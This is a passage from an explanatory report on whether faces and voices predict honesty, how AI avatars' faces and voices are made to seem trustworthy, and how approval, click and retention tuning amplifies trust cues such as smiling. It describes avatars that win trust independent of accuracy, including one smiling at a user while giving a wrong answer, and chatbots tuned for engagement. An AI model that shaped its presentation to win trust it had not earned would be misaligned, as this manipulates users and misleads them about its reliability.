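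With 46 faces, a correlation of 0.06 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.23 to 0.34, so this experiment alone is compatible with the 0.14 that Foo and colleagues found. Rule and colleagues also tested faces of people who had committed more serious offenses. Raters gave 15 executives convicted of fraud, photographed before their arrest, an average trustworthiness rating of 3.85 out of 7, and gave 15 comparable executives 3.97. They gave 25 soldiers convicted of war crimes 4.01, and gave 25 who had received the Purple Heart, a medal for those wounded or killed in action, 4.12. Neither difference was significant. Some of the comparison executives may have committed fraud without being caught.

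Another of their experiments helps explain why some earlier researchers found that people could accurately judge trustworthiness from faces. One team had reported that people rated the faces of America's Most Wanted as less trustworthy than those of Nobel Peace Prize winners. Rule and colleagues compared the laureates with minor celebrities who had been arrested. When raters saw the celebrities' mug shots, they gave the laureates 4.23 for trustworthiness and the celebrities 3.13. When they saw press photographs of the same celebrities, they gave the laureates 3.96 and the celebrities 4.02, so the raters had been responding to the circumstances of the photograph.

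### Whether voices predict honesty

The best test for voices comes from Schild, Stern and Zettler (2020), in *Linking men's voice pitch to actual and perceived trustworthiness across domains*. They recorded 181 men reading a passage aloud. The men also completed questionnaires about their honesty and played a trust game for real money, stating what share of the money sent to them they would return. Ninety-five listeners heard one sentence of about four seconds from each man. One group rated how trustworthy he sounded in general, another whether they would trust him with money, and a third how likely he was to cheat on a romantic partner.

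Listeners agreed about which men they would trust with money (an alpha of 0.87), but the correlation between those judgments and what the men returned was −0.03. With this many speakers, the 95% interval runs from about −0.18 to 0.12, so even the modest correlation that Foo and colleagues found for faces is unlikely here. Judgments of general trustworthiness did not predict the men's answers about their own honesty either. Returns in the money game were predictable to some extent, since one of the honesty questionnaires correlated with them at 0.23.

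Listeners used pitch to decide whom to trust, but it didn't help them. They were more willing to trust deeper voices with money (a correlation of −0.32 between pitch and trust), yet the pitch of a man's voice had almost no relation to what he returned (−0.04). They also preferred livelier voices to monotonous ones, which didn't help them either. Schild and colleagues had expected pitch to predict trustworthiness, partly because they thought listeners would hardly rely on an uninformative cue, but their results give good reason to doubt that argument.

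Infidelity was a partial exception. Men with deeper voices were more likely to admit having cheated on a partner, and women's judgments, but not men's, predicted these admissions. But only 25 men admitted it, and the link with pitch was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for other features of the voice. They later pooled three datasets covering 865 people, and PsyPost's *Men and women with deeper voices are more likely to be unfaithful* (2021) reports that the association appeared in both sexes. All of these findings depend on what people will admit. In Rule's experiment, the students who cheated for longest were, if anything, more likely to say that they had never cheated on a test.

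Voices do seem to carry information about some other traits. Stern, Schild and colleagues (2021), in *Do voices carry valid information about a speaker's personality?*, combined eleven datasets with 2,217 speakers. People with deeper voices described themselves as more dominant and more extroverted, and reported more casual sexual behavior. The estimates ranged from 0.21 to 0.27 standard deviations of the trait per standard deviation of pitch. The standard deviation of pitch covers men and women together, so it is much larger than the usual difference between two men or two women. For agreeableness and conscientiousness, the traits closest to being considerate and dependable, the estimates were 0.03 and −0.02, though Stern and colleagues could not rule out small effects.

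Both voice studies focus on pitch, and the trust-game evidence covers only men reading aloud in German, so they don't rule out that some voices reveal a liar. Still, the pattern is similar to the one for faces. Strangers can tell something about how outgoing a person is, but very little about whether to trust that person with money.

### Why a cheap sign of honesty attracts imitators

Jaeger and colleagues describe a theoretical argument, made by several critics, against the idea that people can judge trustworthiness accurately from faces. If some feature reliably marked trustworthy people, selfish people who had it would also win trust, but they would keep the proceeds. They would do better than honest people with the feature, and their success would undermine the link between the feature and trustworthiness.

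With the Zurich payoffs, a partner who intends to return half the money ends with 27 francs if the sender trusts him and 12 otherwise, so he gains 15 francs from being trusted. A partner who intends to return nothing gains 30. A sign of honesty could separate the two only if it cost the honest partner less than 15 francs and the cheat more than 30. Smiling takes almost no effort for either of them, and the cheat has more to gain from it. As more cheats smile, the smile's validity as a sign of honesty falls toward zero.

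Facial features that people cannot change at will, such as bone structure, also attract trust. In *Unfakeable Facial Configurations Affect Strategic Choices in Trust Games*, Rezlescu, Duchaine and colleagues (2012) showed that players sent 42% more money to trustworthy-looking faces when they had only the face to go on, and 6% more when they also had information about past behavior. But a feature that is hard to fake is not necessarily a sign of honesty. A man born with a kind face needs no extra effort to exploit it, and may learn early in life that he can. In an avatar, such features are not even hard to fake, because a designer can change its bone structure as easily as its smile.

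The imitation argument gives a reason to expect any correlation between a sign and behavior to be small, and to shrink wherever people can profit from copying it. The correlation need not be exactly zero, because cheats may be slow to notice what works, and some features may have links to behavior that imitation has not yet removed.

### Expressions and longer meetings

Those who defend the accuracy of these judgments reply that a cropped, expressionless photograph leaves out most of the cues people use. A fleeting expression is harder to control than a posed one, and a conversation gives cheats more chances to reveal themselves. In *Can we detect cooperators by looking at their face?*, Bonnefon, De Neys and Hopfensitz (2017) concluded from the literature that people can detect cooperators with small but significant accuracy after meeting other players or watching them on video, but find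 it harder from still pictures. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) argue that researchers should test predictions made after face-to-face encounters, since people normally judge each other that way.

Still pictures may give some information about how cooperative people are. In *Accuracy in discrimination of self-reported cooperators using static facial information*, Little, Jones and colleagues asked 193 people whether they would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Viewers judged a blend of the most cooperative people's faces to be more cooperative than a blend of the least cooperative people's. The study measured what people said they would do, which is a weaker test than measuring the money people gave up, as in Zurich.

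Less direct evidence also supports the reply. *Feasibility of Big Data Analytics to Assess Personality Based on Voice Analysis* (2024) cites a meta-analysis by Nalini Ambady and Robert Rosenthal in which observers with little or no acquaintance predicted various outcomes with an overall accuracy of 0.39. Because it covers such a mix of outcomes, the figure doesn't measure how accurately people judge honesty. Rule and colleagues summarize a large body of research in which the average person detects lies only moderately better than chance, mainly because people attend to misleading cues and ignore the revealing ones.

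Results from richer encounters, such as conversations and videos, are mixed. Jaeger and colleagues cite several studies in which people identified cooperative partners after a brief interaction, and one in which small talk with strangers did not help. Video can also give people more cues to misread. In *Effects of sex and sex-related facial traits on trust and trustworthiness*, players who watched videos of their partners trusted women more than men, although the women were no more trustworthy. The videos showed only 20 partners, too few to reveal a small difference in behavior.

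The reply is plausible for people, because those who mean to cheat may not fully control their faces and voices. It does not apply to an avatar built as a relay, because the renderer receives only the words. A longer conversation with such an avatar could still help a user like Ana by giving her more answers to check against the fare rules.

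## Can a face or voice be made to seem more trustworthy?

Strangers agree enough about which faces look honest that a designer can learn the pattern in their judgments and use it to change how honest a face they have never seen looks to them. The designer needs people's ratings of faces, a way to describe faces as numbers, and software that turns altered numbers back into a picture. The same method works for voices.

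### Finding a direction

The designer first has people rate many faces for trustworthiness. Software describes each face as a list of numbers, such as the height of the mouth corners or the width of the jaw, so each face is a point in a space with one dimension per number. The designer then fits a statistical model to find the direction in this space along which the ratings rise fastest. Moving a new face in that direction should make it look more trustworthy.

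In the simplest version, the model predicts the rating of a face $x$ as

$$\text{rating} = a + w \cdot x$$

where $a$ is a constant and $w$ holds one weight for each number in the list. The altered face is

$$x' = x + t\,w$$

and a larger $t$ means a bigger change. Suppose the list has only two numbers, the height of the mouth corners and the height of the eyebrows, and each is 1 (high) or −1 (low) in the faces people rate. Raters give 6 out of 7 when both are high, 5 when only the mouth corners are high, 3 when only the eyebrows are high and 2 when both are low. The model that fits these ratings is 4 + 1.5 × mouth + 0.5 × eyebrows. A new face with its mouth at 0.2 and its eyebrows at −0.4 has a predicted rating of 4.1. Setting $t$ to 0.4 raises the mouth by 0.6 and the eyebrows by 0.2, and the predicted rating goes up to 5.1.

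Features with a weight of zero don't change, so the altered face may still look like the same person. The calculation also doesn't use any information about how the people in the original photographs behaved, so the designer would get the same direction even if all of them had cheated people.

Oosterhof and Todorov built a model of this kind in 2008. For years, researchers used such models on computer-generated heads that looked artificial. In Chicago Booth's *Looking for a Trustworthy Face?*, Stefan Uddenberg, a psychologist who works on these models, compares the heads to mannequins. In 2022 Joshua Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues used machine learning and more than a million judgments of faces to build a model that produces faces that look like photographs. A user can adjust each face to seem more or less trustworthy or intelligent, or to change how it seems on other traits.

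Researchers can also alter photographs of real people. As the last section described, shifting a face 30% toward a trustworthy-looking one led people in a Zurich study to risk more money. *Where You Look Is What You Get* (2026) made a much smaller shift, 13.33%, to only the upper or lower half of each face in photographs of 50 people. Participants saw two half-altered faces in turn and chose the more trustworthy one. The height at which people habitually look at a face predicted their biases in these choices, so an edit to the mouth may sway one user and have little effect on another.

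The designer may not need human raters for every test. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (2026), researchers showed pairs of such faces to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked which person was more trustworthy or competent. The model tended to choose the same faces that people do. A company could therefore use a model to screen thousands of candidate faces cheaply and use human raters only for the last few.

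### Nine versions of "hello"

The clearest demonstration for voices is Belin, Boehme and McAleer's *The sound of trustworthiness* (2017). They ranked recordings of 32 men from the earlier "hello" experiment by trustworthiness rating, then averaged the eight highest-rated voices into one artificial voice and the eight lowest-rated into another. Their software splits each recording into properties such as pitch, timing and breathiness, averages each property across speakers, and recombines them into a natural-sounding voice.

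The difference between the two averages gives the direction. If $L$ is the low-trust voice and $H$ the high-trust one, each version of "hello" is

$$v = L + k\,(H - L)$$

Belin and colleagues made nine versions, with $k$ running from −0.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.25. Values between 0 and 1 blend the two voices, and values above 1 produce a caricature that exaggerates the differences between trusted and distrusted voices.

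Five hundred people rated all nine versions online. The researchers converted each listener's ratings to standard deviations from that listener's own average, which removes differences in how people use the scale. The low-trust voice scored −0.39 and the high-trust voice 0.40, while their caricatures scored −0.67 and 0.80. The most trusted "hello" was one that no speaker had produced, and ratings were still rising at the end of the series. They would presumably fall once the exaggeration became ridiculous, but Belin and colleagues did not test voices that extreme.

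The average ratings of the nine versions correlated at 0.99 with their positions in the series, but averaging over 500 people again hides how much individuals differ. If the difference between each listener's ratings of two voices follows a bell curve across listeners, the published test statistics imply that about 74% of listeners rated the high-trust voice above the low-trust one, and about 63% rated the caricature above the high-trust voice.

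The trusted versions started at a high pitch, dropped in the middle of the word and ended on a strong rise. The distrusted ones started lower and stayed flat or rose slightly. Belin and colleagues think this pitch pattern matters a great deal, but every other property of the voice changed too, so they could not tell how much of the effect came from pitch. They also tested only one word, spoken by men. As a control they built a second series from randomly chosen women's voices, though men's voices would have made a cleaner comparison. Trust ratings barely changed across that series, which suggests that blending and exaggerating voices does not raise trust by itself.

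Belin and colleagues suggested that telephone interviewers could use the technique to get fewer refusals, and they called computer-generated voices for customer service a promising area for its use.

### Fitting a face to one person or one job

A direction fitted to a panel's average ratings captures only the taste its members share. To find out what a trustworthy face looks like to one person, psychologists have long used reverse correlation. They show the person many versions of a face covered in random visual noise, ask her to pick the ones that look trustworthy, and average the noise in her choices. This produces a blurry picture of the face she was implicitly looking for. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* (2022) describes a way to produce a photorealistic picture instead, partly because people's judgments of trustworthiness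 are weaker for faces that look artificial.

Daniel Albohn, Uddenberg and Alexander Todorov have since used machine learning to model an individual's taste from that person's ratings, as Chicago Booth's *Do You Look Trustworthy?* reports. One participant's model of a trustworthy person was a smiling, middle-aged White woman with big eyes. Another's was an older Asian woman with a fairly stoic expression. Participants had rated only neutral faces, so the smile in the first picture came from that participant's own sense of what mattered. When people rated new faces the models generated, they largely agreed about masculinity and femininity but agreed less about trustworthiness, attractiveness and familiarity.

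Earlier work by Albohn and others found that such preferences are hard to change and that neither race nor gender predicts them. A company therefore could not choose a face for Ana using the demographic details in its customer database. It would have to learn from her own responses, by asking her for ratings or by tracking which avatars she keeps talking to.

How trustworthy a face looks also depends on the job. In a further experiment, participants picked the faces they would trust to look after a child, repair a car or handle their finances. Albohn's team turned these choices into images and showed them to new people. People tended to agree on who looked trustworthy for each job, which makes a designer's work easier, but a trustworthy babysitter looked quite different from a trustworthy financial adviser. The job was the largest influence on how trustworthy a face appeared. An airline that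 tested its avatars by asking "how trustworthy is this person?" might therefore pick the wrong face for handling refunds. It would do better to ask whether people would trust the person to handle a refund.

### What generators produce without being asked

Image generators produce trustworthy-looking faces even when the designer isn't trying to increase trust. This is fairly new, since people rated the artificial faces of a decade ago as less trustworthy than photographs.

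Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid reported in 2022 that people rated synthetic faces as more trustworthy than real ones. The synthetic faces came from StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. One makes images, and the other learns to tell them from real photographs. According to The Decoder, participants rated 128 faces, and the synthetic ones scored 7.7% higher for trustworthiness. Smiling does not explain the difference, because 65.5% of the real faces were smiling but only 58.8% of the synthetic ones, as Nightingale and Farid noted in a passage quoted by ZME Science (2022).

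In *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy* (2026), McGuire, Bohacek and colleagues, again including Nightingale and Farid, repeated the comparison with a newer kind of generator called a diffusion model. It learns to remove noise from images, then makes a new picture by starting with noise and removing it step by step. The team compared diffusion faces from Adobe Firefly, older synthetic faces from StyleGAN2, and real photographs from Flickr.

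Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers* describes a study in which 169 people each judged whether 96 faces were real. They were right 58.4% of the time, and they found faces made by diffusion models less realistic than those made by GANs, an older type of generator. A second group rated 96 faces for trustworthiness from 1 to 7. Real faces averaged 4.03, GAN faces 4.36 and diffusion faces 4.70, so the diffusion faces' lead over real faces was about twice that of the GAN faces. Alexis McGuire calls it a paradox that the diffusion faces looked less real than the GAN faces but seemed more trustworthy, and suggests that people judge realism and trustworthiness by different psychological mechanisms.

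The comparison has some weaknesses as evidence about generators in general. One product represents each type, so a quirk of Firefly would look like a property of all diffusion models. Adobe trained Firefly on its own stock photographs and on openly licensed images. If Firefly's faces inherited the grooming, lighting and pleasant expressions of stock photography, the study partly compared professional photographs with snapshots people had put online. The researchers also screened out images with obvious flaws, so the average unscreened face from these generators would probably have scored lower, although a company choosing an avatar would discard flawed images too.

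### Are generated faces trusted because they are average?

The usual explanation for the extra trust is that generated faces are closer to the average human face. People tend to find typical faces familiar, and familiar faces trustworthy. GANs have a known tendency to produce typical faces, because their users often apply what engineers call the truncation trick. A GAN makes each face from a point $z$ in an internal space, and points far from the center $\bar{z}$ tend to produce odd or flawed images. Users therefore pull each point inward:

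$$z' = \bar{z} + \psi\,(z - \bar{z}), \qquad 0 < \psi < 1$$

With $\psi = 0.5$, every face moves halfway toward the center. The pictures get cleaner and the faces look more alike. If people find faces near the center more trustworthy, this step, meant to improve image quality, also makes the faces seem more trustworthy.

In *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, Ivory and Nightingale (2026) tested this on the 1,200 faces McGuire's team had assembled. Software located 478 landmarks on each face, such as points along the lips and eyelids. The researchers averaged the real faces in each of eight groups (women and men in each of four racial categories), then measured how far every face was from its group's average.

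Both kinds of synthetic face were slightly more average than the real ones. More average faces were rated more trustworthy in only 10 of the 24 combinations of group and image source. They were rated less trustworthy among real East Asian men, and the other 13 combinations showed no significant relationship. The link was strongest for White women generated by the GAN, whose ratings rose by 0.66 points for each standard deviation of averageness. It was close to zero for synthetic East Asian faces.

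The last column gives a rough estimate of how much of the extra trust could be explained by averageness. The synthetic faces were about half a standard deviation more average than the real ones. Across the eight groups, each standard deviation of averageness went with a mean increase in trust of about 0.29 points for GAN faces and 0.17 for diffusion faces. The estimates multiply these increases by the difference in averageness between synthetic and real faces.

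| Faces | Distance from the average face | Trust rating | Lead over real faces | Lead that averageness could explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real (Flickr) | 0.053 | 4.03 | – | – |
| GAN (StyleGAN2) | 0.046 | 4.36 | 0.33 | about 0.15 |
| Diffusion (Firefly) | 0.047 | 4.70 | 0.67 | about 0.08 |

Averageness might account for almost half of the GAN's lead but only about an eighth of the diffusion model's. It can't explain why people trusted diffusion faces more than GAN faces, because the two sets were equally average. Ivory and Nightingale also point out that diffusion models don't use the truncation trick, so the trick can't be the only way generators produce typical faces.

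Measured averageness may also differ from what viewers see. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026), participants rated diffusion-generated faces as slightly more distinctive than real ones, the opposite of what the explanation requires. They rated synthetic and real voices as about equally distinctive. But in *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*, Dolan (2026) describes evidence that AI faces look "hyper-average" and that people with exceptional face recognition notice this. Ivory and Nightingale found no sign that averageness affected whether people judged a face to be real.

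Beauty may also make AI faces seem more trustworthy. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, gave image generators simple prompts that never mentioned looks. Human raters found the faces from all 23 generators they assessed more attractive than photographs of real people, by 0.34 to 2.06 points out of 7. This may be partly because developers tune the generators on images people prefer. The added attractiveness probably doesn't increase trust much, because in a hiring experiment by the same team, AI faces picked for their attractiveness got only slightly higher trustworthiness ratings.

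No single feature has been shown to produce the lead McGuire's team found. Ivory and Nightingale's statistical model, which combined averageness, image source, gender and race, explained about 41% of the variation in trust ratings. It did not include happiness or femininity, both of which people are known to respond to. A generator could easily be making its faces look slightly happier and more feminine.

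### The same person, photographed and generated

McGuire's team compared real and synthetic faces of different people, two-thirds of whom did not exist. In *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures*, Long, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared real and AI-generated pictures of the same people. They collected at least eight stock photographs of each of 12 people and used them to train Remini, an app that produces new professional-looking portraits of its user. From the app's output they chose portraits that roughly matched a real photograph in composition and expression. They showed the pictures to 817 American adults as social media profile photos. Some of the real and some of the AI-generated pictures carried a label crediting AI, and others carried a label crediting a professional photographer.

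The AI portraits got higher ratings for image quality, but labeling a portrait as AI lowered those ratings. On average, neither a portrait's real origin nor its label significantly changed how trustworthy the person seemed. In an exploratory analysis, people who said they knew little about AI thought less of both the portrait and the person when they saw the AI label, while people who said they knew a lot thought better of both.

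This result is compatible with the one from McGuire's team and helps to interpret it. If AI generation by itself made faces look more trustworthy, the Remini portraits should have looked more trustworthy. They didn't, which suggests that AI faces' lead comes from the faces that generators invent. Remini had to keep its user recognizable, and the researchers had matched the expressions, so little else could vary. A designer creating an avatar can choose any bone structure or expression.

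The experiment could have missed a small effect. It used only 12 people, and it compared AI portraits with polished stock photographs, which are harder to improve on than snapshots. The data on Remini's portraits also date from December 2023, so they are weak evidence of what current generators can do.

Avatars in the older sense of digital characters provide similar evidence. In *Avatars versus the people*, Nasser Oesterreich, Fysh and Bindemann (2026) made 3D scans of 40 people, turned the scans into animated-style heads, and compared still images of the heads with passport-style photographs of the same people. In the first experiment, participants rated the avatars as much less realistic. Even so, only 14 of the 50 participants mentioned avatars or computer-generated faces before the researchers did. In later experiments, avatars and photographs got similar ratings for trustworthiness,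 dominance and attractiveness. People seem to read a face's features much the same way whether or not it looks quite real, which fits McGuire's suggestion of two mechanisms.

### What a label does to a smile

Telling users that a face is artificial might cancel its effect, since a smile with no person behind it cannot show good intentions. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study that supports this. Researchers showed people real photographs and said that some were AI-generated. When viewers believed a smile was AI-generated, the usual emotional response in their brain activity largely disappeared, but their response to angry faces did not change.

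Mitrevska's team then varied both the real source of a face and its label, and recorded brain activity in 30 people. An earlier group had reliably recognized the AI faces as artificial. Brain responses to AI and human faces were similar, but labels attracted early attention, and incorrect labels prompted people to reassess the face. The signal that tracks emotional engagement did not differ between conditions, so it is uncertain whether a label makes an artificial smile seem less warm. Neither experiment measured trust. Long's team did, and found no average effect.

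Labelling something as AI may matter more when people are comparing AI with humans. Mitrevska and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants read identical Airbnb host profiles. Telling participants that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only when they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI writing. Ana deals with one avatar at a time and has probably met several like it, so her situation is closer to the condition in which the label made no difference.

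### Realistic and cartoon-like avatars

Designers have long worried about the uncanny valley, the idea that an almost-human figure makes people uneasy. In *Balancing realism and trustworthiness*, Baake, Schmitt and Metag therefore expected a cartoon to win more trust than an imperfect imitation of a person. They used HeyGen, a commercial video generator, to make one-minute videos in which a realistic or cartoon-like avatar, either male or female, explained research on gene therapy for color blindness. The script was always the same, so this was a swap test with ratings as the outcome.

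The 491 participants rated the avatar's expertise, integrity and benevolence, and found the realistic avatars more trustworthy. The two styles may not have differed much in realism, since viewers in a pretest with an earlier version of the videos rated the realistic avatars only 0.43 points higher than the cartoon-like ones on a five-point realism scale. The study also covers only one topic, and the best style may depend on the setting. Baake and colleagues cite earlier research in which people trusted realistic characters more for medical tasks and stylized ones more for casual conversation.

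Viewers also thought the male avatars had more expertise than the female ones. Both said the same words, and Baake and colleagues had given them the same synthetic voice within each style.

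## How are avatars tuned on human approval, and what does that select for?

A designer can make a face look trustworthy on purpose, but approval tuning can have a similar effect without anyone mentioning trust. Approval tuning means adjusting a system so that it produces more of what people rate highly, choose or keep using. Suppose the airline's vendor makes two clips of the avatar telling Ana that she has fourteen days. The words are the same, but the avatar smiles slightly in one. The vendor asks people which clip they prefer, repeats this for thousands of pairs, and trains its generator to make more clips like the winners. If people tend to pick the smile, the avatar will smile more, even if nobody at the vendor has noticed the pattern.

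### From choices to scores

Training can take far more comparisons than people have time to make. Developers therefore often train a preference model, which predicts which output people will prefer. It gives each clip $x$ a score $r(x)$, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts two scores into the probability that people prefer clip $A$ to clip $B$:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

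Two clips with equal scores each win half the time, and a clip that scores 1 point higher than the other wins 73% of the time. Developers adjust the preference model until these probabilities fit people's choices as closely as possible. If people choose the smiling clip 60% of the time, its score should end up about 0.41 higher than the other's.

The developers then train the generator, using the score as its reward, the number it should make as large as possible. But the preference model only approximates human judgment, and a generator trained too hard can drift toward strange clips that score well and that people dislike. Most developers therefore hold the generator near its starting point by subtracting a penalty:

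$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $\pi_0(x)$ is the probability that the original generator makes clip $x$, and $\pi(x)$ is the probability after training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The generator that does best on this combined measure is

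$$\pi(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{\,r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each clip's original probability by a factor that grows with its score.

That factor can turn a mild preference into a nearly constant behavior. Suppose the original avatar smiles in half its clips, and people prefer the smile 60% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the tuned avatar would smile in 60% of clips. With $\beta = 0.1$, which *AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026) used in one stage of tuning video advertisements, it would smile in 98%. Real training usually stops short of this ideal solution but moves in the same direction.

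### Tuning without a separate preference model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the generator on people's choices without first building a preference model. Rearranging the solution above gives each clip's score in terms of the generator's own probabilities:

$$r(x) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)} + \beta\log Z$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the $Z$ term cancels. For each pair, with $x^+$ the preferred clip and $x^-$ the rejected one, developers can then minimize

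$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(x^+)}{\pi_0(x^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(x^-)}{\pi_0(x^-)}\right)$$

This quantity falls as the preferred clip gains probability relative to the rejected one, compared with where both started.

*Hallo4* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to animate portraits. Five existing systems each animated a face to the same speech recordings. Annotators gave every video two scores from 1 to 5, one for how well its movement matched the audio and one for how natural and realistic it looked, including whether the expression suited the words. The researchers averaged the two scores and trained on the best and worst video for each recording, leaving out near-ties.

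All five videos had the same soundtrack, so the accuracy of the words could not affect which one won. The procedure resembles a swap test, but its results train the generator to produce whichever delivery people liked.

### What annotators are asked to judge

HeyGen's June 2026 model takes a short video of a real person and generates new videos of that person speaking. According to *Avatar V* (2026), by HeyGen's research team, more than 100 freelance annotators compare pairs of generated clips on how well each preserves the person's identity, how natural the expression is and how closely the lips match the sound. HeyGen uses these choices to train reward models and for direct preference optimization (DPO). Its main method combines rewards for identity, movement and visual quality with a KL penalty.

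Trust is not one of these criteria. But an annotator who finds a slight smile more natural than a neutral mouth unintentionally favors a trust cue. HeyGen's results don't show how often this happens, because its evaluations measured attributes such as lip synchronization and visual quality, not perceived trustworthiness.

HeyGen pays annotators bonuses partly for agreeing with the reviewers who audit their work, and it reports agreement above 85% on every type of task. This makes the training data more consistent, but it also discourages annotators from following their personal tastes. Their choices therefore mostly reflect consensus, whether or not the cues they share indicate that a speaker is reliable.

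Other developers train a model on a small number of human judgments, then use it to produce many more. In *FantasyTalking2*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had annotators judge about 10,000 clips of people talking and trained a preference model on the results. The model then labeled 410,000 pairs without further human help. If the annotators shared a bias toward some expression and the model learned it, that bias would affect all 410,000 labels.

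The simplest design for voices is that of Fish Audio's Drama 3, a speech generator released in October 2026 that follows directions such as "softer and warmer". The company's previous model had separate rewards for matching the script, sound quality and resembling the reference speaker. According to the *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report* (2026), these rewards could penalize a laugh, a long pause or a whisper even when the directions called for one. Fish Audio therefore replaced all three with a single preference model trained on people's choices between pairs of takes. The generator performs each script eight times, and each take's reward is its predicted win rate against the other seven, according to the preference model.

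Fish Audio limits how much the generator changes without using a KL penalty. It takes only a few training steps, each based on 1,536 requests, and ignores any part of a score beyond three standard deviations from a fixed average. The preference model receives the script and the reference recordings, so it can give a lower score to a take that garbles the words or changes the voice. But it compares takes of the same script, so whether the script is true doesn't affect the comparison.

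### When "preference" means something else

Some preference optimization doesn't use anyone's stated preferences. In *Avatar Forcing*, Ki, Jang and colleagues (2026) wanted an avatar that reacts while the user is talking, for example by nodding or smiling back. Real listeners tend to be rather stiff in recordings, and a model trained on those recordings was stiff too. The researchers corrected this with DPO, using pairs they built automatically. The "preferred" example was a real person's motion from a recorded conversation, and the "less preferred" one came from a model that received only the avatar's own speech and so could not react to the user.

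The two examples differ mainly in responsiveness, so the training increases responsiveness. People judged only the finished avatar, which they preferred to the strongest competing system more than 80% of the time, so the method isn't approval tuning in the strict sense. It still trains the avatar to mirror its user, which Tavus says builds trust. The avatar's motion depends on its own speech and on the user's voice and movements. If Ana smiles with relief at hearing "fourteen days", the avatar is likely to smile back, even though the answer is wrong.

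### Tuning on retention, clicks and sales

Companies can also learn from what customers do, without asking them for feedback. In an early example, *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained text chatbots with a reward that counted only signs of laughter typed by users, such as "ha" or "lol". These bots became extremely supportive and cheerful compared with others.

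Chai, an app where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters, tuned its bots to keep users talking. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a model on the app's logs to predict whether a user would keep chatting after a given reply (*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*). The bot then drafted several replies at each turn, four in one set of experiments, and sent the one the model scored highest. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and user retention rose by more than 30%. The team planned to keep retraining both the bot and the scoring model on new conversations, which would let the effects build up.

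Advertisers now apply the same method to video. Bu's team at ByteDance made twelve videos for each product and showed them to TikTok users at random until each had at least 1,000 views. They then paired the most-clicked video with the least-clicked one, and trained a Bradley–Terry preference model on a million such pairs. The model picked the more-clicked video only 61% of the time, but tuning the system on its scores and a separate quality reward still raised the click rate by 2.72% over the untuned system. The rate at which clicks led to purchases or other desired actions rose by 2.63%.

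The ByteDance team tuned the choice of editing strategy and the detailed plan for each video. *MAPS* (2026) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, that tunes advertising scripts and raised clicks, conversions and revenue per user. *CutAgent* (2026) comes closer to tuning trust cues. It assembles advertisements from a catalog of elements, using a reward trained on clicks. One element is a recommendation from an influencer or expert, which "builds credibility". If expert recommendations attract clicks, the reward favors using them more, whether or not the expert knows anything about the product.

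Avatars sell goods in live broadcasts on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026), by the Taobao Live team, reports that a new version of its sales agent increased views of product pages by 0.91% per user. But the team used page views only to compare finished versions. The training rewarded things like accurate replies and correct use of tools. It changed the language model that writes the avatar's words, not the systems that produce its voice and face.

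The work on clicks and sales mostly concerns scripts, video plans and replies, but an advertiser could also choose a face or voice by how well it sells, without training anything. TikTok's *How to create Avatar videos with Symphony Creative Studio* explains how to choose an avatar from a library, give it a script and pick its voice. An advertiser who runs the same script with sixteen avatars and keeps the one that sells best has selected on appearance alone.

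### How far selection moves a cue

The size of the effect is easy to work out for best-of-16 selection, in which a company makes sixteen versions and keeps the one with the most approval. Measure approval $r$ and the strength of a smile $c$ in standard deviations from their averages. If both follow bell curves and correlate at $\rho$, then

$$c = \rho\,r + e$$

where $e$ averages zero and is independent of approval. Picking a winner by its approval affects the smile only through the first term. The highest of sixteen random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the smile rises by $1.77\rho$. For a correlation of 0.35, that is 0.62 standard deviations. A quality uncorrelated with approval doesn't move at all.

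| Versions to choose from | Average approval of the winner | Average smile of the winner (correlation 0.35) | Original versions that smile less than this | Accuracy (correlation 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.56 | +0.20 | 58% | no change |
| 4 | +1.03 | +0.36 | 64% | no change |
| 16 | +1.77 | +0.62 | 73% | no change |
| 100 | +2.51 | +0.88 | 81% | no change |
| 1,000 | +3.24 | +1.13 | 87% | no change |

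The 0.35 is only an illustration, but a cue can reach it without swaying individuals very strongly. A preference model trained on many people's choices learns mainly what they have in common. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.25, as in the earlier example, a cue that correlates at 0.175 with one person's ratings would correlate at 0.35 with the average of a very large panel.

Training the generator has the same kind of effect. Suppose the smile in the original clips follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, and the reward is linear, $r = wc$. Putting these into the solution for the tuned generator gives

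$$\pi(c) \;\propto\; e^{-(c-\mu)^2/2s^2}\; e^{\,wc/\beta} \;\propto\; e^{-(c-\mu-ws^2/\beta)^2/2s^2}$$

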